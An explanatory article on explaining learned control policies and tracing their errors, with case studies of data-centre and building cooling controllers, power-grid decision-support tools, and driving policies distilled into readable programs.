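# Explaining the policies of deployed control systems and tracing their errors

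## What a control policy is and what its explanation must answer

A control system keeps a process close to where people want it. For example, a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, and an autopilot holds an aircraft on its course. The part that chooses what to do next is the controller, and for most of the history of engineering, people wrote its rule by hand. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program instead learns the rule. It tries actions or studies logs of old ones, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores. The resulting rule is the policy. It is often a neural network, and nobody can read a network's numerical weights the way they would read a handwritten rule.

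The method first became known for its use in games and simulators, and it now also controls physical equipment, including the cooling in Google's data centres. The people who own this equipment, supervise it on the night shift, or have to account for it when the water gets too hot want the policy explained, but they do not all want the same thing from the explanation.

### The vocabulary, in a small cooling plant

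In an invented example, a plant circulates chilled water through a building, and a controller decides once an hour how many chillers to run. Each hour, the building's heat load warms the water by some number of degrees, and each running chiller cools it by 3. The water must not exceed 12 degrees.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes such problems as Markov decision processes, the field's usual form. The state, sₜ ∈ S, is everything about the plant at time t that affects what happens next, which here means the water temperature and the load. The action, aₜ ∈ A, is the number of chillers. State and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). In the invented plant this step involves no chance, and the new temperature is the old one plus the load minus 3 for each chiller. The reward,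 rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ), is the score for the hour. A plant owner might choose the negative of the electricity used.

The policy turns states into actions. In general, it assigns a probability to every action and draws one, written aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ). A deterministic policy is a function, π(s) = a. The invented plant has a deterministic policy: run one chiller when the water is below 10 degrees and two when it is at 10 degrees or above. Its only input is the temperature. Real controllers, too, usually receive less than the full state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention wear in motors and build-up in pipes, which no sensor measures. The information the controller does receive is called the observation.

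A trajectory is the record of one run, τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …). The following run of the plant starts at 8 degrees and omits the rewards.

| Hour | Temperature at start | Load | Chillers running | Temperature at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 13 |

At the end of the fourth hour the water stands exactly at the limit. In the fifth hour it goes over.

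The last term is the action value, the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, then π]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q is the value of taking a given action now and following the rule afterwards, even if the rule would choose a different action now. For example, the rule calls for two chillers when the water is at 11 degrees, but Q can also be calculated for running just one this hour. Many learned controllers estimate Q for every available action and take the action with the highest value.

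### The demand

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to moving reinforcement learning from research to working systems, including delays, scarce data, safety limits and operators' desire for explainable policies. They argue that the people who own and operate real systems need reassurance about the controller's intentions and insight into the cases where it fails. After an error, these people also need to be able to find out where it came from.

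"Intentions" here means the outcomes a policy works towards over the longer run. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think these matter most when a policy has found an unexpected way of doing its job. An operator who sees chillers switch on at an odd hour cannot tell a clever saving from a fault without some idea of what the policy is working towards.

One explanation will rarely do all of this. A forecast of what the controller plans for the next six hours shows much about what it is set to do, but very little about why the water overheated last week. Someone deciding where to install the controller can use a list of conditions under which it tends to fail, but that list doesn't show which of those conditions caused a particular accident.

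Explanations also need a measure of quality. For most of the obstacles, the 2019 paper gives a formula, such as the number of violations of each safety constraint or the amount of data a method needs to reach a minimum performance. For explainability, it instead lists "User Evals". It proposes showing people the policy and testing how well they understand its intent, for instance in experiments with paid online workers. This test is useful, but a person could pass it and still not know what caused a particular error.

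A year later, a larger team followed up with *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). They simulated eight of the nine obstacles and trained two leading algorithms against them on four tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. With mild delays, noise, sensor faults and other disturbances combined, one algorithm's average score on the humanoid task fell from 934 to about 103. The team left the ninth obstacle, explainability, for a future version, on the ground that evaluating it objectively "is not trivial". They suggested some possible approaches, such as building a policy out of well-defined sub-tasks, but offered no test, so an algorithm could get the top score on every measure in the suite even if no one could explain what it did.

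### Who asks, and what they ask

The most systematic list of people with a claim to an explanation is in a draft standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers transparency for autonomous systems, from care robots to medical software. The draft has since become IEEE Standard 7001–2021, and *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, a data set on people's reactions to robots, used it as a guideline. The draft names five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It treats designers and operators as people who apply the standard, so it is less useful for working out what they need to know. The questions below are roughly those of the five groups, plus owners and developers.

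- The operator, who supervises the running system and can override it, asks: why did it just do that, and what would it do if the load jumped? Winfield and colleagues make these two questions, in general form, the top two levels of transparency for end users.
- The owner asks whether the controller is after the things the owner is paying for, and whether it is good enough to leave switched on.
- The developer asks what to change. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that explanations for this group have to be detailed and have to fit into the work of refining a policy.
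- The regulator or certifier asks whether the system is right, meaning that it meets its specification, and whether it is the right system for the purpose.
- The investigator asks what happened, in what order, and what was going on inside the controller beforehand.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses ask what the investigators' findings mean, and whether the manufacturer followed sound procedures.
- The affected person or bystander asks whether this is a machine at all, what it is recording, and why it treated them as it did.

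Stakeholders can want conflicting things from an explanation. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), a regulator wants formal documentation, an end user wants something simple, and a manager wants something that builds trust. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that stakeholder groups are not always clearly separate. At a small plant, for example, the operator on duty may well also be the first investigator.

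The manager's wish needs some care, because trust is useful only when it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on the system as much as its performance in the situation deserves. Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the known risks of giving people explanations.

### Policy, sequence, action

The research literature on explaining policies is large, and researchers have not agreed on how to classify it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and proposes classifying methods first by whether they explain the whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action.

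In the invented plant, an explanation of the policy would be that the second chiller comes on when the water reaches 10 degrees. An explanation of one action would be that two chillers ran in the third hour because the water had reached 10 degrees. An explanation of the sequence would have to cover all five hours and show how the water warmed from 8 degrees to 13.

Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. He suspects that the field inherited its habits from research on classifiers, which sort one input at a time and so have no sequences to explain. This imbalance is awkward for accident investigators, because an accident develops over a sequence of actions, and the one that looks worst in the log may have been the best option left by then.

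An interpretable policy is one that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of a policy that stays unreadable. A surrogate is a readable policy trained to imitate an opaque one. It serves as an interpretable policy if it takes over control of the plant, but if the original network still controls the plant, the surrogate is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong about what the network does. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates and 54 that learn an understandable policy directly.

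An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the action. Saulières uses the related term fidelity for how closely an explanation matches the model's decision process, and he lists user satisfaction as a separate property. An explanation can easily satisfy a user without being faithful. Suppose an onlooker explains the plant's five hours by saying that the controller runs one chiller when the load is 4 and two when it is 7. This explanation is simple, sounds sensible and matches every action in the record, but it is false because the load is not an input to the controller's rule. To expose the error, one has to go beyond the record and ask a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if one thing had been different. With water at 8 degrees and a load of 7, the real policy would run one chiller, not the two that the onlooker's explanation implies.

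Agreement with past behaviour is weak evidence of faithfulness, particularly when the record is short or the conditions in it tend to change together. User approval is not evidence of faithfulness, and researchers seldom collect it. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 tested their method in a user study.

### Where an error can enter

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. According to John Thomas, who teaches hazard analysis at MIT, the legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer's internal model then had the lander on the ground, so the computer shut down the descent engines, and the lander fell and hit the surface at 50 miles an hour (Thomas, 2025, *Developing STPA Scenarios*). The rule for shutting down the engines worked as its designers had written it. The hardware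 also worked as designed (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*). An investigator who checked the parts one at a time would therefore have found nothing broken.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the whole control loop. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) diagrams the points where trouble can start: the sensor, the feedback, the controller's model of the process, its decision making, the actuator that carries out the command, and the process itself. Errors in learned controllers can also start before the run, because much of their behaviour comes from training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes training data and learning methods in its scheme for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Together, these schemes suggest six origins of error.

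| Error origin | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The controller received false, late or missing information | Sensors that stick at one value or drop out, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated in 2020 |
| Prediction | The controller's picture of the present, or its expectation of what comes next, was wrong | A pump has lost efficiency, and the same command now achieves less |
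| Objective or constraints | The goal or the limits in the controller differed from what people wanted | A safety limit that everyone assumed and, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed in 2019, nobody specified |
| Decision rule | With sound information and a sound goal, the controller still chose badly | A coding agent that writes its own card-payment form where a safer ready-made one exists, from Ezell and colleagues |
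| Training data | The examples behind the policy were wrong, or lacked the cases that mattered | Logs from an old controller that contain hardly any safety violations |
| Execution and supervision | The action did not take effect as chosen, or the people who could have stepped in did not | A vehicle whose brakes respond with a delay |

The rows can overlap. Gaps in the training data usually show up as a bad decision rule, and an honest report would then name both. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to classify a cause wherever it best points to a remedy. The lander's error could also fit two rows. It entered at observation if one expects a touchdown signal to be true, and at the decision rule if one thinks the software should have rejected that signal so far above the ground. Naming an origin partly means deciding which component should have handled the problem.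 Finding the decisive step, the one whose correction would have turned failure into success, is a different task because it shows when the mistake happened but not why.

How far an investigator can trace an error depends on what the system recorded. Winfield and colleagues set out a scale of five levels. At level 2, a robot keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, so an investigator can compare its inputs with its outputs. Level 3 adds the high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. A wrong prediction or a wrong goal would probably show only once those reasons are logged, but logged reasons may not be faithful. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the written reasoning that language-model agents produce as they work, but warn that it does not always match the reasoning behind the action. A log of the run is also not enough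 to trace errors that began in training. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for each new version of a model, recording the data, feedback and learning methods that went into it.

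## What operators asked for in cooling plants and power-grid control rooms

In 2016, Google's data-centre operators began using a learned system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment. They vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. By 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly, a change that Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, attribute to the operators' feedback. The operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but acting on them took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know if they could have the savings without the manual work, and Gamble and Gao mention no request for explanations.

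Power-grid operators have also received recommendations from software. They made the decisions themselves and wanted to know much more about each option.

### Safeguards in place of vetting

Every five minutes, Google's 2018 controller reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different actions would affect future energy use. It picks the action with the lowest predicted use among those that meet a set of safety limits, and sends it to the data centre.

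Eight safeguards replaced human review of the controller's recommendations. Before a command takes effect, the controller discards low-confidence actions, and both the cloud software and the local control system check the chosen action against their own lists of limits. While the controller runs, software monitors those limits continuously, and the cloud and the plant stay in constant contact. If the controller breaks a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes to the equipment. The old handwritten rules remain available as a backup, and the operator can override the controller at any time.

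These safeguards restrict what the controller can do and limit the damage if it does something wrong, but none of them explains why it took an action. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy efficiency still grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Their baseline is the plants' own past performance, so other changes during those months may account for part of the gain.

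The controller still surprised its operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, said he was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The surprise was welcome, and an engineer could understand it afterwards from the physics.

Researchers who study aircraft cockpits use the term automation surprise for when an automated system does something its crew did not expect, even if the system is working as designed. For example, an autopilot climbing to a chosen altitude switches itself to a different mode as it gets close. A pilot who misses the switch is mistaken about what the autopilot is doing, and may give a command that would have been right a few seconds earlier but now has a different effect. Pilots can look up an autopilot's modes in a manual, but a learned policy has no such manual, and if it keeps learning,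 it may behave differently next winter than it did this winter.

### The control loop in the Trane trials

A later version of Google's controller ran in two live trials with Trane, a company that makes cooling equipment and building controls. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system, which they call BCOOLER, in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish. One site was a university. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both, BCOOLER took over from handwritten rules supplied by Trane. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

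1. It reads 50 observations, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on.
2. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. An action has 12 parts, including a temperature setting for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Candidates that break any of 59 constraints on actions drop out here.
3. Ten neural networks predict the results of each remaining candidate. They share one design but started training from different random weights. Each makes 25 predictions, one for energy use and one for each of 24 constraints on what the sensors may read.
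4. BCOOLER discards candidates that it expects to break one of those 24 constraints.
5. It scores the rest on predicted energy use and picks one.
6. The building's own management system checks the action and can modify it before passing it to the equipment.

Disagreement among the ten networks serves as a measure of uncertainty. Write μ for the average of their predictions and σ for the standard deviation, which measures how far they spread. For an upper limit u on a sensor reading c, a candidate survives step 4 only if

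μ_c + ασ_c ≤ u

In the trials α was 1. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F and the networks predict 44.6 on average with a spread of 0.5. The average plus α times the spread is 45.1, so BCOOLER rejects the candidate even though the average prediction is within the limit. In step 5 BCOOLER usually takes the candidate with the highest value of −μ_E − ασ_E, where E is energy use, so uncertainty counts against an action there too. In 5 percent of cases it explores instead, adding the uncertainty term to favour promising actions whose effects it does not yet know well, and picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. The networks are retrained every day on the data collected so far.

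Luo and colleagues made some of these choices with the building's managers in mind. The usual action value is a discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each five-minute step, energy used an hour from now would count for about 89 percent of energy used now. No meter in the building shows such a total. BCOOLER instead predicts average power over a fixed period, which was 15 minutes in the trials:

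Q_E(s, a) ≈ average power from now until 15 minutes from now

Luo and colleagues chose a fixed period over discounting for technical reasons and because, they say, facility managers find it easier to understand. A manager can compare the prediction with the meter 15 minutes later. The predictions for the 24 constraints are just as concrete, because each is the highest or lowest value that a particular sensor will reach.

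Keeping energy and constraints separate also meant that managers didn't have to decide how much energy a degree of overheating is worth. They would have needed to decide this under a common alternative, which combines everything into one score and subtracts a penalty for each breach. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such numbers from people.

The horizon was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a sensible choice had to account for at least that much time ahead. The engineers took this decision away from the networks and wrote rules for it, using their knowledge of the plant and its past data. As a result, people could read the policy for one of the most consequential decisions in the plant.

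Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, and the analysis left out the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it broke the sensor constraints about as often as Trane's rules. Alternating days gives better evidence than a comparison with the previous year. The engineers had also tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. However, both trials took place between seasons, and BCOOLER's advantage was smaller in hot weather with a heavy load.

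### Two errors and their origins

The networks in early versions of BCOOLER predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly changed when the proposed action changed. The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this fault. It was serious because BCOOLER works by comparing predictions for 100,000 actions, and nearly identical predictions gave it little basis for choosing among them.

The engineers found the fault with sensitivity tests. They took a recorded moment from the plant, changed one part of the action, left everything else fixed and looked at how the prediction changed. The early networks' predictions did not change at all. The engineers used advice from cooling experts and an analysis of past data to work out what change to expect. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of around 200 tons (700 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. A test could start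 from a moment with two chillers running, change the number to one and check whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction and by about the right amount.

Eventually the engineers had a few dozen such relationships and many automatically generated tests, which they combined into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / normᵣ

The average runs over relationships and recorded moments, and normᵣ puts relationship r on the same scale as the others. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. It is a limited check of faithfulness, because it tests whether the model that chooses the actions responds to them as the engineers think it should, but not whether the model is right about relationships that nobody thought to test.

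The fault came from the training data. Trane's fixed rules took the same action under the same conditions, and many settings in the logs never changed. A network trained on such logs can score well on accuracy by predicting energy use from the weather and the load alone. Luo and colleagues diagnosed this by considering how the logs were produced. They did not use data attribution, which scores individual records by their influence on the model.

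The engineers first cut the networks' inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and divided the network into parts, each with only the inputs that mattered for its own predictions. This sometimes made ordinary predictions less accurate, which they accepted in return for capturing the effects of actions better. The networks still failed to learn some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. So the engineers switched to training only on data from BCOOLER's time in control, although the old logs were about ten times larger. BCOOLER had tried many different actions, so its data made it possible to separate the effect of a pump from the effect of a hot afternoon.

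The second error was easier to notice. In some control cycles BCOOLER produced no action, and the plant went back to Trane's rules. When the engineers retraced the filtering steps, they found that the constraints had eliminated every candidate. They traced this to a set of conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to correct them. The separate filters made this much easier, since an engineer could see which constraint had rejected which candidate. In a single network trained to respect all the constraints, the same conflict would probably have shown up only as strange behaviour.

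Here the errors came from the objective and constraints, and from how people had produced them. A facility manager can look at a situation and say whether something is wrong, but had never needed to write down every rule in advance in mathematical form. One rule for a water temperature nested a minimum inside a maximum inside another minimum and depended on six other quantities. Some constraints turned out to be so tight that Trane's rules also broke them.

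The engineers also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of Trane's rules. Several times, Trane's rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. These comparisons revealed constraints that were too strict even though they had always left BCOOLER at least one action, and the engineers and Trane relaxed them.

The same reviews explained some behaviour that would have puzzled an operator. In one case, BCOOLER set a chiller to 47°F although the main supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the sensor on the main supply, so a setting of 47°F produced water that measured 45°F where the constraint applied. BCOOLER had learned this difference from the data. Whether the setting was safe depends on which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was reading low, the water was too warm, and neither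 the controller nor its constraint check could have detected this.

Luo and colleagues could not say how much each fix contributed. To measure one properly, they would have had to run two versions of the controller side by side across different weather and loads, and three months was too short for that. Performance did improve during the trial, and they suggest better models, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. The sensitivity tests show that the changes to the inputs made the networks respond to actions more as the engineers expected, but it is unknown how much energy that saved.

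### Choosing between options on the power grid

A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. If a line carries more than its limit, automatic equipment may disconnect it, and the power then flows through other lines and can overload those too. Operators can relieve an overload, which they call congestion, by having power stations change their output. This is known as redispatch and is expensive. They can also reroute the power at very little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations. Whatever they do, the grid should keep working if any one component fails, a requirement known as N−1.

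TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, built a tool to help its operators with the cheaper remedy. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in one part of the grid. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the grid will be safe the next day. It offers strategies that each specify how the substations should connect the lines at every step of that day.

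This first version searches through the possible layouts without using a learned policy. It scores strategies on five objectives: the load on the lines in normal operation, the load after a failure, how often the layout changes, how many substations run in a split arrangement, and how much switching each change requires. To find different compromises, the software weights the objectives in many random ways and calculates the best strategy for each weighting. It then selects 20 to 30 distinct strategies, and the simulator that TenneT's operators already use checks the results.

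The operators wanted the screen to show a table comparing the strategies on each objective, detailed load results for any strategy, drawings of the altered substations in the familiar style of their existing software, and which equipment could not be switched remotely. These requests concern what would happen if the operators chose an option and whether they could carry it out, not how the algorithm found it.

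In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. They argue that people rely on a tool more sensibly when it gives evidence for and against several options than when it makes one recommendation to accept or reject. Viebahn also co-wrote the paper. The argument is about design and does not include data on how much operators relied on GridOptions.

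According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, though they left a detailed analysis over many days to a separate article. The search could have produced new strategies every day, but operators have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they apply it to a real grid, and a daily supply of new ones risked overwhelming them. The calculations also took too long. TenneT therefore gave its operators a fixed shortlist and recalculated only the expected results each day. The developers could add new strategies about once a month after going through them with the operators, so the operators got much of the explanation in advance, when there was time for it.

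Operators have also explained to developers why they would reject a proposal. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators possible grid layouts and asked whether they would switch to them, "and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software. This addresses the difficulty the Trane engineers ran into, because a person who can't list every rule in advance can often say what is wrong with a particular proposal. In more recent planning work at TenneT, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, optimise four criteria that operators use, including the worst line load under N−1 and the number of switching actions.

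### What an operator needs before deciding

The French grid company RTE has worked on a broader assistant for its control rooms. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which the operator still makes the decisions and is responsible for them. For each problem, the assistant would show how urgent it is, what may have caused it, which actions are available and how well each is expected to work. If a forecast is uncertain, the assistant would also give the likely reason, such as missing data. After the operator acts, it would report what happened, because operators often get little feedback on their decisions.

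Marot and colleagues use a small scenario to show why a single recommendation is not enough. At 7:00 in the morning, forecasts indicate possible trouble in one area at 8:30 and in another at 9:00. The first problem has only one remedy, which the operator must start within a few minutes. The second has three remedies, and all can wait. An operator who sees only "take action A" can't weigh the chance that the 8:30 forecast is wrong, that the early remedy will make the second area less secure, or that the trouble at 9:00 will disappear by itself.

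Simulations give an idea of what these choices look like in numbers. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, tested a learned controller on a simulated grid with 118 substations. Operators can set a preference between 0, which allows only redispatch, and 1, which allows only switching. Over about 245 congested days, Fuxjäger and colleagues obtained these results:

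| Preference | Congestion left, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with switching only | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The three middle settings leave almost the same congestion, so the choice between them depends on how an operator weighs the cost of redispatch against the trouble of switching. Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happens to switching plans when the forecast is wrong. They raised or lowered all wind power by 10 percent, or raised it by 25 percent in either the east or the west and lowered it by the same amount in the other. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with potentially disastrous overloads.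 An operator would want to know which plans these are, but can't tell from a plan's expected result under the original forecast.

The same group's prototype assistant, described in the 2022 paper *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, recommends actions in under a second, shows the likely outcome of each, and leaves the final decision to the operator. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, assume a similar arrangement, in which the operator can accept a recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. They also point out that such controllers can be sensitive to small errors in their input data. Errors in the grid data can also make the forecast of an action's effects less accurate.

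For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Stef Koster (2025) observed eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts and spoke with four. During his visit, congestion appeared that no forecast had predicted. A senior operator isolated part of the grid as a quick fix, which temporarily put the system at greater risk, and then searched several separate systems for the cause. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not include the causes of predicted problems, so operators had to work those out themselves. They checked the software's results against other sources before acting because they were responsible for the decision. These operators clearly needed to know the causes of problems as well as receive forecasts, but Koster saw only one working day, so we can't tell from his account how common such episodes are.

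### When safeguards can stand in for explanation

At Google and Trane, safeguards could replace the vetting of each action largely because there was a safe fallback. The old rules had run the cooling plants acceptably for years and could take over at any moment. Small breaches of the sensor constraints were also tolerable. On the power grid, the simplest fallback is to return the substations to their standard layout. But on the day that Viebahn and colleagues use as an example, that layout would have left the grid overloaded for many hours if a component failed, so somebody had to choose an alternative and be able to defend the choice.

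The pace of the work also matters. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an operator who had to read a justification for each would be in the same position as Google's operators in 2016. TenneT's operators make their plan the evening before and can wait an hour for the software. They have less time for urgent decisions on the day itself, so it makes sense to study the likely options beforehand.

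Even in a cooling plant, safeguards miss faults they weren't designed to detect. A controller whose predictions ignore its own actions can waste energy for months without breaking any limits. An uncertainty estimate may not reveal the problem, since ten networks trained on the same uninformative logs can all make the same wrong prediction. When a safeguard does trip, it gives engineers little information about the cause. At the Trane sites, some faulty sensor data was discovered only after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant, and engineers then had to find out why. Because of the safeguards, the operator on shift didn't need to understand every action, but the developers still needed sensitivity tests, comparisons with the old rules and long conversations with the people who knew the plant.

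The human override is the safeguard most vulnerable to automation surprise. An operator who sees a chiller set to 47°F when the limit is 45°F has to decide whether to intervene. Marot and colleagues warn that this judgement can weaken over time, because automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn their grid and leaves them the hardest cases, which require more skill than before. They recommend that operators keep solving problems by hand as part of regular training, even when an assistant could do it.

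## Driving and Pong policies rewritten as programs and decision trees

At the two Trane sites, engineers wrote the rule for the number of chillers by hand, which made one important part of the controller readable. In two experiments published in 2018, an algorithm wrote the readable rules instead. After a neural network learned the task, the algorithm searched for a short program or decision tree that acted like the network and could replace it.

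### A program that drives a car

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The controller reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. The network learned to drive from a reward that depended on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line.

The programs use a small language with numbers, arithmetic and if-then-else. Its "peek" operation returns a single past sensor reading, such as the latest, and "fold" combines several, for instance by adding them up. The language allows far too many programs to search through, so the researchers also supply a sketch, which is a template for the program. Their sketch for TORCS allows only programs that switch between PID controllers. PID control is a standard engineering method that corrects a quantity according to its present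 error, its accumulated past error and its rate of change. The search has to find the sensors, the constants and the conditions for switching.

It works like this:

1. The network drives a lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The algorithm generates a pool of programs that imitate the network, tries them in the simulator and starts from the one with the highest reward.
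3. The current program drives a lap. For every situation it meets, the algorithm looks up what the network would have done and adds that to the record.
4. The algorithm generates programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants and picks the one closest to the network.
5. If the new program earns more reward than the old one, the algorithm goes back to step 3. Otherwise it stops and returns the old one.

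Closeness in step 4 is the total difference between the two sets of actions over the record H:

distance(program) = Σ_{h ∈ H} ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

Searching for reward directly is harder, because the reward adds up over a whole lap and can jump when the program changes slightly.

On a difficult track called Aalborg, the search found an acceleration program equivalent to this one:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then target = 0.44 else target = 0.40

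acceleration = 3.97 × (target − latest RPM)
             + 0.01 × (sum of target − RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − latest RPM)
```

RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line. The program ignores the other 27 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.40, or 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line.

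A reader can work out any of the program's actions by hand. Suppose the car is off the centre line and the last five engine speeds were 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38. The three terms come to about 0.08, 0.002 and −0.49, so the command is about −0.41. The program eases off although the engine is still below its target speed, because its speed is rising fast. Nobody could do the same for the network, which has three layers of 600 units and some smaller ones.

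Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. These are the average lap times in minutes and seconds:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |
| Program found without step 3 | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |
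| Program found without the sketch | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |

The readable driving policy was 13 percent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 percent slower on the harder one, but its steering varied much less and it handled faults better. With its two essential sensors blocked half the time on the easier track, it drove 1,976 metres before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. It also finished all four new tracks that Verma and colleagues tried, while the network crashed on every one.

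Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program in that last result carried over to new conditions better than the networks simply because it drove more slowly. They halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap, and about 70 percent of those also finished each of the two new tracks. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 learned the track, but all four finished both new ones. Their average lap on Aalborg took 2:24, faster than the program's. Cautious driving therefore explains much of the program's advantage, though more than half of the cautious networks never learned their training track.

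### Why a copy drifts, and which mistakes matter

Without step 3, the search found no program that could finish a lap. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to copy a driver, trains a student on a record of what the driver does. But a good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the record has few examples of how to recover from the edge. When the student makes a small mistake, it ends up somewhere the driver never went. It has no examples to copy there, and its next mistake takes it further away.

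Step 3 resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) tested on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The student acts, the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the right action, and the student trains again on everything collected so far. The training data therefore includes states the student reaches through its own mistakes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared DAgger with behaviour cloning while producing about 40,000 simple copies of trained networks. The copies made with DAgger earned more reward on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

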